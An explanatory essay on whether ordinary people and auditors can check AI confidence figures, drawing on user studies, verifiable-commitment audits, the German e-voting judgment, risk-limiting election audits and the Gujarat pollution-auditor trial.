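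The remedy is to test the model on data that is independent of both the model and its training. Luck and colleagues achieve this by changing the order of events:

1. The company commits to its finished model.
2. The auditor draws new test cases at random and reveals them to the company.
3. The company proves how the committed model performs on them.

The company can't adapt the model to the test, because a changed model wouldn't match the commitment. An auditor using Confidential Guardian can also keep the reference set private until the company has committed.

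Random samples vary, so the auditor needs a margin. Suppose customers want an error rate of at most 5%, and the auditor tests 10,000 fresh cases with a margin of 2 percentage points, passing any model that gets up to 7% of them wrong. Under Luck and colleagues' formula, the chance that the sample's error rate differs from the true rate by more than the margin is at most 2 × e^(−2nd²), where n is the number of cases and d is the margin. In this example, the limit is 2 × e^(−8), or about 0.07%. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less will almost certainly pass, and one with a true error rate above 9% will almost certainly fail.

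Halving the margin of error to 1 percentage point requires 40,000 cases. At the speeds in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, a proof covering 10,000 cases would take about 70 minutes for the loan model and more than five weeks for the face model. These sample sizes are for overall accuracy. Bounding the error in each confidence bin would require enough fresh cases in every bin.

An auditor can use fresh cases only once if the company sees them during the audit, because the company could adapt its next model to them. This is a serious difficulty for insurance, where collecting 10,000 real decisions at 20 a week would take almost ten years. The auditor could instead pay experts to judge invented claims, but then customers would have to trust the experts' judgement and the realism of the claims. Random sampling also doesn't protect customers if insurers change their rules after the audit.

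### Can a proof avoid test cases?

In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) try to avoid depending on a test set. They note that test sets can contain errors and miss changes in the real world, and that nobody can directly certify performance on unknown data. Instead, they make a series of small changes to the model's parameters and measure how much its errors on the training data increase after each one. Models whose errors increase less tend to do better on new data.

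The company can prove this measurement without revealing the training data. For an image model called VGG-11, the proof took about 89 minutes. Tan and colleagues estimate that proving every step of the model's training would have taken 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years.

In their experiments, the measurement flagged some poor models that ordinary test accuracy had missed. But the link between stability and performance on new data is largely statistical, so a good result is evidence that a model will perform well, not a guarantee. The method also assumes that the training data is authentic, and Tan and colleagues explicitly exclude companies that can freely choose or forge it. A verifier would need a trusted source for the data, or further proof of where it came from.

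### What is still taken on trust

For the householder's assistant, the checks would leave her in the following position:

| Check | What it settles | What is still taken on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain, with the latest fingerprint held elsewhere | Nobody has altered the earlier entries since that fingerprint was recorded | The entries were true, and the company left nothing out |
| Second record by an independent writer | The company's log agrees with what the other writer saw | The other writer is accurate and independent, and nothing bypassed both records |
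| Commitment | The company can't exchange the model unnoticed when it has to prove results against the commitment | The committed model is the one the company advertises |
| Proof of one answer | The committed model produced this answer and confidence score from this question | The score is a good guide to whether the answer is right |
| Confidential Guardian | The calibration error is within the public limit in every bin of the reference set | The reference set covers cases like hers, its answers are correct, and the limit is strict enough |
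| Commitment followed by fresh test cases | The model's accuracy on cases from the same source is very likely within the stated margin | The auditor drew the cases fairly and kept them secret, their answers are correct, and future customers will resemble them |

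## Can ordinary people use the confidence figures and sources they are shown?

A sound confidence figure helps the householder only if she notices it and lets it affect her decision. If a figure is wrong, she has to find that out and use that knowledge to make a better decision. In experiments, most people respond to confidence figures, but few can tell without help when the figures are wrong, and a warning doesn't always improve their decisions.

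### Noticing the figure

A few words of doubt can change how people treat an answer. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but") had a weaker effect that may have been due to chance.

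Confidence labels also have a strong effect. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI that was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 26% right.

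Some participants first gave a wrong answer and then saw the right one from the AI. The researchers' score for these cases is above 1 if people mostly kept their wrong answer and below 1 if they mostly switched. It was 0.53 when the AI was highly confident and 5.96 when it was only slightly confident.

Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, but by only 2 points when the reverse was true. Fregosi and colleagues call these two kinds of advice calibrated and miscalibrated, but even a calibrated assistant gets some of the answers it labels 90% wrong, and they would count each of those as miscalibrated. The results show how closely people follow the labels, but not how much a company's users would gain from a lower calibration error. The two kinds of advice also came with different puzzles, in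 a fixed order, which may explain some of the difference.

Participants rated the usefulness of each piece of advice from 1 to 4. Highly confident advice averaged 2.48 and slightly confident advice 1.87, while calibrated and miscalibrated advice were much closer, at 2.21 and 2.09. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the miscalibration without being able to name it. Even so, a company that wanted good ratings would gain more by making its assistant sound confident than by correcting its confidence figures.

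### Discovering that the figure is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people can recognise when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. They asked 126 people to say whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each participant chose a city, saw the AI's choice and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. Participants were split into three groups of 42. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60% in the first, 70% in the second and 80% in the third.

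Participants practised on ten photos without being told the right answers, then said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 12 of 42 people recognised the underconfident AI, and 11 of 42 recognised the overconfident one. Random guessing would have produced about 14 correct answers in each group. Most people thought the confidence figures were about right.

They had very little evidence for judging the AI. Without the right answers, they could only compare its choices with their own, and people working alone got about 65% of the photos right. Even with the right answers, ten photos would have been too few to establish a 10-point gap, because the margin of error at 70% accuracy is about 28 points.

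In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants before the practice photos which kind of AI they had and what that meant. They also gave the right answer after each practice photo and the AI's accuracy at the end. This time 32 of 42 people recognised the underconfident AI, and 31 of 42 the overconfident one. About a quarter of each group still gave a different answer. Since the researchers had already told participants which kind of AI they had, this mainly shows that most people will accept a warning.

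With enough feedback, people can discover miscalibration for themselves. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that claim. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. They did this 50 times, earning a cent for each correct judgement. The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so only the confidence figure could help. The AI was right half the time, and its figures followed one of four patterns:

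| AI's confidence | Best rule for the participant | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Believe it above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Believe it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Believe it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Believe it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula:

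log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the participant's own estimate of the chance that the AI is right. The number b represents general trust in the AI, and w is the weight the participant gives to differences in its confidence. Someone who takes the figures at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. After each trial, the model adjusts both numbers in proportion to how far v was from the outcome (1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong).

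In the overconfident group, average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and average w rose from about 0.5 to 2.8. With those averages, participants would have read a stated confidence of 60% as about a 70% chance of being right at the start and about a 32% chance by the end.

Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants still judged no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. By the end, these participants gave the AI's confidence almost no weight (w averaged 0.01). They had learned to ignore the figure, but had not learned that a high figure meant the AI was probably wrong.

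The task was easier than most real ones because participants got immediate feedback on every judgement and the AI's confidence figures were unusually informative. An ideal observer could have used them to judge 97% of the cases correctly. Real confidence figures are often far less informative. In the models without reasoning that Kumaran tested, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly to moderately better than chance, so no cut-off for accepting answers would have worked nearly as well.

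Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing. The householder may wait weeks for her insurer's decision, and she may make only a few claims in her life. A claims adviser who uses the assistant every day and sees the outcomes has a much better chance of learning how much to believe it.

### Acting better because of it

Li and colleagues also measured whether people who knew about the miscalibration made better decisions. After the practice photos, participants in both experiments judged 30 more without feedback. In the table, "help" means the warning and practice feedback in the second experiment, and the gain is the rise in accuracy from people's first answers to their final ones.

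| AI's average confidence (accuracy 70%) | Advice adopted, without help | Advice adopted, with help | Gain without help (points) | Gain with help (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 70% | 57% | 59% | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 70% | 46% | 7.2 | 8.0 |

The warning made people much less willing to follow the overconfident AI, but their gain hardly changed. They rejected more of its advice, both good and bad. They also reported trusting its predictions less, although the predictions were as accurate as before.

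A better response would have been to take about 10 points off each confidence figure and keep following the AI where it was still the better guide. The warning may have made this harder because its example was an AI that stated 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

Calibrated confidence figures helped more than warnings about miscalibrated ones. People who saw calibrated figures gained about 12 points in both experiments, significantly more than the groups who saw miscalibrated figures. The researchers wrote the AI's answers and figures in advance for an easy-to-understand task, so the benefit could be much larger or smaller with a real assistant.

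Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, found much less benefit from calibration. They showed 150 people forecasts of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 played loan officers. They rated each application, saw a predicted chance of repayment and could then change their rating. Everyone saw 20 cases and learned each outcome. Calibrating the model cut its average calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. But people's decisions followed the calibrated predictions only about as closely as the uncalibrated ones.

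This doesn't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues. Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between predictions and decisions, which doesn't change if every prediction is too high by the same amount. People could therefore have cancelled too many picnics because of inflated forecasts without lowering the correlation.

Nizri and colleagues adjusted the calibrated figures for the way people perceive probabilities. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people tend to treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. If people treat a stated 90% as though it were 80%, the system can display 90% when the true chance is 80%. In both tasks, participants' decisions correlated more strongly with the adjusted figures than with the plain calibrated ones. Their ratings of trust in the model didn't differ significantly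 between the two versions.

The adjustment makes verification harder, because an auditor who compared the displayed figures with outcomes would find them miscalibrated. It would also mislead a householder who takes the figures literally. The study measured how closely people followed the figures, not whether they decided well.

### Links and citations

An assistant can also show its sources, which seem easier to check than a percentage. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to web pages relevant to the answer, while others got citations drawn at random from earlier participants' questions.

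Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. After Ding and colleagues allowed for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations added 0.39 points. Random ones added only about 0.13, which could easily be chance, so this result gives little support to their conclusion that even random citations raised trust.

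The researchers took each answer from ChatGPT and then searched Google for pages that matched it. So even the relevant citations weren't the sources of the answers, though they may support them.

People rarely looked at the citations. The researchers counted hovering over a citation, which revealed its web address, as a check. By that generous standard, participants checked a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. More people did so when shown five citations (59 of 101) than when shown one (24 of 96).

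When people checked random citations, their trust in the answer averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. If there were no real effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 38% of the time (p = 0.38). So random citations had no detectable benefit for trust once people had looked at them. But the comparison uses fewer than 200 checked answers, and it doesn't show that checking caused the lower ratings, since people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it.

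Seeing an irrelevant address didn't noticeably lower people's trust in the chatbot's later answers. Ding and colleagues didn't test whether people could tell correct answers from wrong ones, so their experiment doesn't measure how often the extra trust was misplaced.

### Answers that are cheap to check

A source is more useful when the reader can quickly compare it with the answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this by comparing explanations with probabilities on two kinds of task, though no experiment here directly varied how much effort checking took.

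In one experiment, 100 people completed visual patterns. They got 24.6% right on their own and between 53.5% and 60.5% with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Adding the AI's probabilities, a written explanation or a heatmap of the important parts of the image made no significant difference.

In another experiment, 80 people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, which asks readers to follow arguments in short texts. The AI's answers were again right 60% of the time.

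| What people saw | Questions answered correctly | AI errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Answer and an AI's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

Only the people who saw the AI's explanations did better than the AI alone. Being able to compare each step of an explanation with the text in front of them, which they couldn't do with a probability, may have helped. But participants could check the experts' explanations in the same way, and those helped much less. Participants rated the AI's explanations as clearer, which could account for some of the difference. Even the group that saw the AI's explanations failed to correct more than half of its errors.

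Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. An explanation then made them more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied a trivia tournament in which teams answered a question, saw suggestions from two AI systems and then chose a final answer. The 23 players were experienced competitors, so they probably judged the suggestions better than most people would. When a team and an AI disagreed, the AI's confidence predicted who was right little better than chance. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

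The team was asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. Carbon had the higher confidence, but anyone with a periodic table can see that nitrogen is correct, because boron is number 5, nitrogen is 7 and fluorine is 9. The team had already chosen nitrogen and kept it.

The teams' errors fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds as they practiced. But a second opinion could also mislead them. When a team started with a wrong answer and one AI agreed with it, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. The householder could have the same problem if she has misread her policy and one assistant shares her mistake.

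A policyholder asking whether her insurance covers a leaking bath would probably get more use from an assistant that quoted the relevant clause and gave its page number than from one that only said it was 92% confident. She could confirm in a minute that the clause exists and covers water leaking from a bath. It would take her much longer to check that no exclusion elsewhere in the policy overrides it, and she might need a lawyer to tell her what "gradual damage" means.

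### What explanation does the law require?

EU law sometimes entitles people to an explanation of an automated score. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating firm, had used an automated assessment to rate the customer's credit as insufficient. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*. An Austrian court found that the firm had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by not giving "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least by not adequately explaining why it couldn't.

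The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). A bare formula doesn't meet that standard. If the firm had sent the customer an equation with 40 weights, few people could have worked out from it why the score was too low, or noticed that the firm had used an old address.

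According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the firm must instead describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. heise online's *ECJ* adds that the firm doesn't necessarily have to disclose the algorithm. It may be enough to explain how much the result would have changed with different personal data. For example, the firm might tell a customer that they would have passed if they had lived at their address for two years instead of six months.

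The customer can check an explanation like this against what they know about themselves. If they have in fact lived there for five years, they can spot the error without knowing any statistics. But the explanation doesn't show whether people with the same score usually fail to pay their bills. Checking that would take a record of past scores and whether those people paid.

A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must let a data protection authority or a court weigh its interests against the customer's and decide how much the customer may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded trade secrets from the right to information. If the authority or court keeps some of the material secret, the customer has to rely on its judgement about that material.

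The ruling concerns automated decisions about a person, so it probably doesn't cover advice from the householder's assistant. She would have a stronger claim to an explanation if her insurer had used an automated score to refuse to pay for the damage.

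## Has any check been built that needs no expert?

A person who receives an explanation of her credit score still can't test the score herself, but German constitutional law requires that citizens be able to check an election result without an expert's help. Paper ballots make this possible because anyone can watch officials empty the boxes and count the votes. Engineers and statisticians have found ways to keep much of that openness when computers do the counting.

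### The German judgment

In Germany's 2005 parliamentary election, about two million people voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored the votes electronically and printed only the totals, leaving no paper record of individual votes. After two people challenged the election, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* that using these machines had been unconstitutional. The court said citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

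The court based this rule on the constitution's commitments to democracy, a republic and the rule of law. It reasoned that elections in a republic are the joint concern of all citizens, so monitoring them is also the citizens' job. In its view, the state's duty to run elections properly can't replace monitoring by citizens.

Another, practical reason for the court's decision was that one faulty or corrupted program can change every vote on a machine, or on every machine that runs it. Falsifying paper votes takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery.

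The authorities had taken precautions, and the court found them insufficient:

| Precaution | The court's objection |
|---|---|
| A federal institute tested sample machines | The tests take place long before the vote, and only specialists can judge them |
| Seals protected the machines and stored votes | Nobody could tell whether the machine had recorded the votes correctly in the first place |
| Officials compared the number of votes with the number of voters | The totals can match even if the machine gave votes to the wrong party |
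| The machine could read its stored votes again | A recount inside the machine would repeat any error made in recording them |

The interior ministry had refused to release the test reports, citing Nedap's trade secrets. But the court said that even publishing the reports and the source code would help little, because most citizens couldn't evaluate them. The same objection probably applies to cryptographic proofs that a machine ran the approved program.

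The court still allowed computers in elections. A machine may print a paper record for the voter to check, or scan a ballot the voter has marked by hand. The court left open whether other technology could meet its standard. It accepted that postal voting limits public monitoring because postal voting lets more people vote, but it did not accept faster results as a reason to use unverifiable machines. It also declined to order a new election, partly to protect the standing of the parliament already elected.

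### Software independence

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, had already named the property the Nedap machines lacked. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software can't cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome.

Rivest (2008), in the published version of the paper, suggests imagining a criminal who can secretly replace all the software. If the criminal can change the winner without risking detection, the system depends on its software. The criminal would succeed with the Nedap machines. If voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them, the criminal can make the scanner report false totals, but the ballots still record how people voted, and a hand count can expose the fraud.

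Rivest describes this approach as verifying the election results rather than the voting system. It avoids having to prove that complex software has no errors, which he considers effectively impossible.

The definition requires only that people could detect the error. A scanner system with paper ballots is software-independent even if nobody looks at the paper, though Rivest thinks officials should always audit. He calls a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the outcome without rerunning the election. Paper ballots usually allow this, because a hand count supplies the correct result.

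### Auditing an election with dice

Counting every ballot by hand is slow, and a random sample is often enough to confirm the winner. A risk-limiting audit checks such a sample, and its risk limit is the maximum chance that it will confirm a wrong winner. With a limit of 5%, if the reported winner is wrong, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count, which corrects the result.

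*A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (Huang, Rivest and colleagues, 2020) reports that officials have run pilot audits of this kind for more than 50 elections in 14 US states and Denmark since 2008. In 2017, Colorado became the first state to complete one statewide.

Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, describe a simple version called ballot polling, in which auditors draw individual ballots at random. Suppose computers report that Adams beat Baker by 55% to 45%. With a risk limit of 5%, the audit could go like this:

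1. Officials list how many paper ballots are in each batch and where each batch is stored.
2. People roll dice in public. The digits form a seed, a starting number that a public program turns into a list of random ballot numbers.
3. Officials fetch each ballot on the list and read it in front of observers.
4. The auditors start a running score at 1. They multiply it by 1.1 for every vote for Adams and by 0.9 for every vote for Baker.
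5. If the score reaches 20, they stop and confirm that Adams won. Otherwise they draw more ballots or count them all.

If the first batch holds 230 ballots and the second holds 312, ballot number 254 is the 24th in the second batch. A photograph in Democracy Fund's *Knowing It's Right* (2020) shows the ten-sided dice San Francisco used in a pilot audit. In Merced County, California, the four people present at a 2011 audit each contributed two digits to the seed. Nobody should know the seed before the ballots and results are fixed, because a cheat could use it to work out which ballots the auditors would draw and change only the others.

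Each multiplier is how likely a randomly drawn ballot would be if Adams won 55%, divided by how likely it would be in a tie. This gives 1.1 for an Adams ballot (0.55 / 0.5) and 0.9 for a Baker ballot (0.45 / 0.5). If the first five votes are for Adams, Adams, Baker, Adams and Baker, the score goes from 1 to 1.1, 1.21, 1.089, 1.198 and 1.078. After 600 ballots that split 330 to 270 for Adams, the score is about 20.2, and the audit stops. If Baker had led 330 to 270 instead, the score would be about 0.0001.

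### Why the audit stops at 20

If the election was really a tie, half the ballots multiply the score by 1.1 and half by 0.9, so the average multiplier is 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who planned to stop at £20 would have more than £1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets.

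If Adams actually lost, the bets are worse than fair, and his chance of reaching 20 is even lower. This is why a limit of 5% requires a score of 20, and a limit of 1% would require a score of 100.

The average number of ballots needed to confirm a correct result is roughly 2 × ln(1/risk limit) / margin², a formula given in *DiffSum* (2015). The margin is the difference between the candidates' shares:

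| Result | Margin | Average sample at a 5% risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 0.20 | About 150 |
| 55 to 45 | 0.10 | About 600 |
| 52 to 48 | 0.04 | About 3,700 |
| 51 to 49 | 0.02 | About 15,000 |

Individual audits vary a lot around these averages. For the 55 to 45 result, about one in ten would need more than 1,200 ballots.

The number of ballots that need checking hardly depends on the number of voters, unless the sample is a large share of the ballots. In the 2008 presidential election, Californians cast 13.7 million ballots, and Barack Obama reportedly received 61.1% of the vote. Lindeman and Stark calculate that checking about 97 ballots would have been enough, on average, to confirm his victory there at a risk limit of 10%.

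When an election has more than two candidates, auditors keep a separate score for the winner against each loser. *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) gives an example in which the candidates received 50%, 30% and 20% of the vote. At a 5% risk limit, auditors have to check at least 14 ballots, and about 123 on average.

### What an observer can check

| Part of the audit | What an observer can do | What they have to accept |
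|---|---|---|
| Storage | Watch the boxes and compare the number of ballots in a batch with the list | Nobody added, removed or changed ballots out of sight |
| Dice | Watch the roll or contribute a digit | The dice are reasonably fair |
| Choice of ballots | Put the same seed into the public program and compare the results | The program gives every ballot an equal chance |
| Reading | Look at each ballot | The legal rules for unclear marks |
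| Running score | Repeat the multiplication with a calculator | Nothing further |
| Stopping rule | See that the score has passed 20 | The argument about fair bets |

The mathematics is probably the easier part to accept, because an observer who doubts the argument about fair bets can ask for a full count, which needs no statistics. The German judgment concerned machines with no paper record, so it doesn't settle whether a sample would meet the court's standard.

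Storage is harder to verify. Lindeman and Stark warn that without convincing evidence that the ballots are intact, an audit may be "mere theater". If someone has swapped the ballots in a box, using dice to choose a fair sample won't reveal the swap.

The paper ballots also have to show what the voters chose. Some US voters use a touchscreen that prints their ballot, and *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* notes that most voters evidently don't check the printout. If the machine prints the wrong name and the voter misses it, the audit will confirm the wrong vote. Voters who do notice can ask to mark another ballot, but officials can't tell whether the machine or the voter made the mistake.

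### The cryptographers' lost key

Some voting systems use cryptography instead of paper, and in principle they offer voters more than a recount does. Rivest says they can let anyone detect lost or changed votes, or an incorrect total, while keeping each vote secret.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), an academic society for cryptographers, uses such a system, called Helios. IACR (2025) announced that its members would vote from 13 October to 14 November to elect a president, three other officers and three directors, but the election ended without a result.

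In a toy version of such a system, each voter hides a 1 (yes) or a 0 (no) by adding a random number to it. Three voters publish 413, 95 and 231, which add up to 739. If their random numbers add up to 737, two people voted yes, and no voter has had to reveal their vote.

To stop anyone from opening the result early, the system could split the 737 into 300, 250 and 187 and give one part to each of three trustees. But if one trustee loses their part, the other two can't recover the total. (Real systems use encryption keys instead of these sums.)

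The IACR lost an election result this way. In a notice that Schneier quotes in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, the association explains that all three trustees had to provide their shares and that one had "irretrievably lost their private key", which it calls an honest human mistake. The association cancelled the election and arranged to rerun it.

Turner reported for the news site Digit that, for the rerun, the association replaced the trustee and changed the rule so that any two of the three keys would be enough to open the votes. In the toy version, the trustees could hold 747, 757 and 767, which lie on a straight line that starts at 737. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore its starting value. But two trustees could now also collude to open the votes, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

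The lost key did not produce a false result. Outsiders could see the problem, because the election page showed which trustee's key was missing, according to heise online's *WTF*. But seeing it didn't help anyone count the votes, whereas officials who lose the key to a ballot box can cut off the lock.

Ordinary voters would need expert knowledge to judge whether the encryption in a cryptographic election protects and counts their votes as promised. They can run a checking program, but then they depend on the people who wrote it. This is a larger obstacle for them than one lost key, which doesn't show that cryptographic elections are generally unreliable.

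### Could the public audit a confidence report?

The statistics of ballot polling apply easily to AI systems. Suppose an insurance assistant states 90% confidence in some of its answers, and a consumer group wants strong evidence that more than 80% of them are right. The group draws these past answers at random and multiplies a running score by 1.125 (0.9 / 0.8) for each right answer and by 0.5 (0.1 / 0.2) for each wrong one.

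If only 80% of the answers are right, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5, which is 1. The bets are fair again, and the group can stop when its stake has grown 20-fold, with at most a 5% chance of approving the assistant wrongly. If 90% are right, the group will need about 80 answers on average to reach that point, and anyone with a calculator could follow the arithmetic.

An equivalent of the ballot box is much harder to find. Voters mark or check their ballots before the software counts them, but a confidence report comes out of the software. The report is software-dependent, in Rivest's terms, because if a fault turned a 62% into a 92%, the householder would have no separate record that could reveal it.

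Customers could keep copies of the assistant's replies and the insurers' decision letters, giving the consumer group a record of forecasts and outcomes that the AI company can't alter. But customers who send in their copies aren't a random sample, and they may be more likely to do so if the assistant misled them. To draw a fair sample, the group would need a complete list of the assistant's answers, which the company usually controls.

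An election also settles a single question by a standard agreed before the count. The candidate with the most valid votes wins, and officials have rules for reading unclear marks. Insurance answers have no such standard, so people would have to agree on one before the audit.

Once they had agreed on a rule and collected the outcomes, they could count the right answers by hand. This count is the easiest part of public checking to provide for a confidence report, at least where outcomes exist.

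Even a well-run audit would cover only past answers. An election audit samples the ballots that decide the winner, so its conclusion applies to the result in dispute. The consumer group, however, samples from a collection that doesn't include the householder's new question about her bath. If the audit fails, a full count of past answers can correct the company's accuracy claim, but she won't get back the money she has already paid a builder.

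Rivest's advice to verify the result instead of the system may be more useful to her, because the assistant's software can't change her printed policy. If she checks the answer against the policy, she won't learn whether 92% was the right figure, but she could find out that the answer is wrong before she relies on it.

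## Who checks the auditor?

Most people can't test an AI system's confidence reports themselves, so they depend on an auditor. The auditor usually depends on the company being audited, which may choose the auditor, pay it or decide what it sees. The best evidence of how much this dependence matters comes from a trial with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant picks and pays its own auditor, who measures the pollution on three visits and reports the results to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for a false report, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

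*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors' pollution reports were very unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

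Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly split 473 plants into two groups of nearly equal size. One group stayed under the old system. For the other, the researchers made four changes during 2009 and 2010:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a common pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits.
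4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's figures matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

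Under the new system, that share fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Better firms joining the scheme can't explain the improvement, because firms that worked under both systems at once also reported fewer readings as within the limit at plants under the new one. Some false reporting probably continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

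The plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

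The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report, made nearly all the reductions in pollution. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases. For plants just over the limit, it did so in less than 10%. Honest audits probably wouldn't have reduced pollution if the regulator had ignored them.

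Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but the researchers didn't randomise that change separately. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Repeat measurements would do little if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors with a reputation for leniency would still attract business.

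The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors. If that happened, somebody would have to check the colleges.

### What carries over to AI

A second team can check an audit of a chimney's emissions by measuring them with the same equipment, and the law sets a limit to compare them with. An AI audit comes closest to this when it tests calibration on a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, because a second auditor can rerun the test. Even then, the result can depend on the prompt and the rule for marking answers.

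Suppose an auditor marks 1,000 of the insurance assistant's answers, and a second auditor re-marks 200 of them, chosen at random. If the first auditor passed 60 answers that were plainly wrong, the second should find about 12 of them. But if two honest experts would disagree about 50 of the 1,000 answers, the second auditor will find about ten disagreements even if nobody cheated. If the first auditor also deliberately mis-marked ten answers in the company's favour, that would add only about two more disagreements, which could easily be chance.

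Many AI audits have no agreed quantity to measure. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, says it is very difficult to make test results informative about anything outside the test's setting. Two auditors who disagree about whether a model is safe may both be honest but have tested different things.

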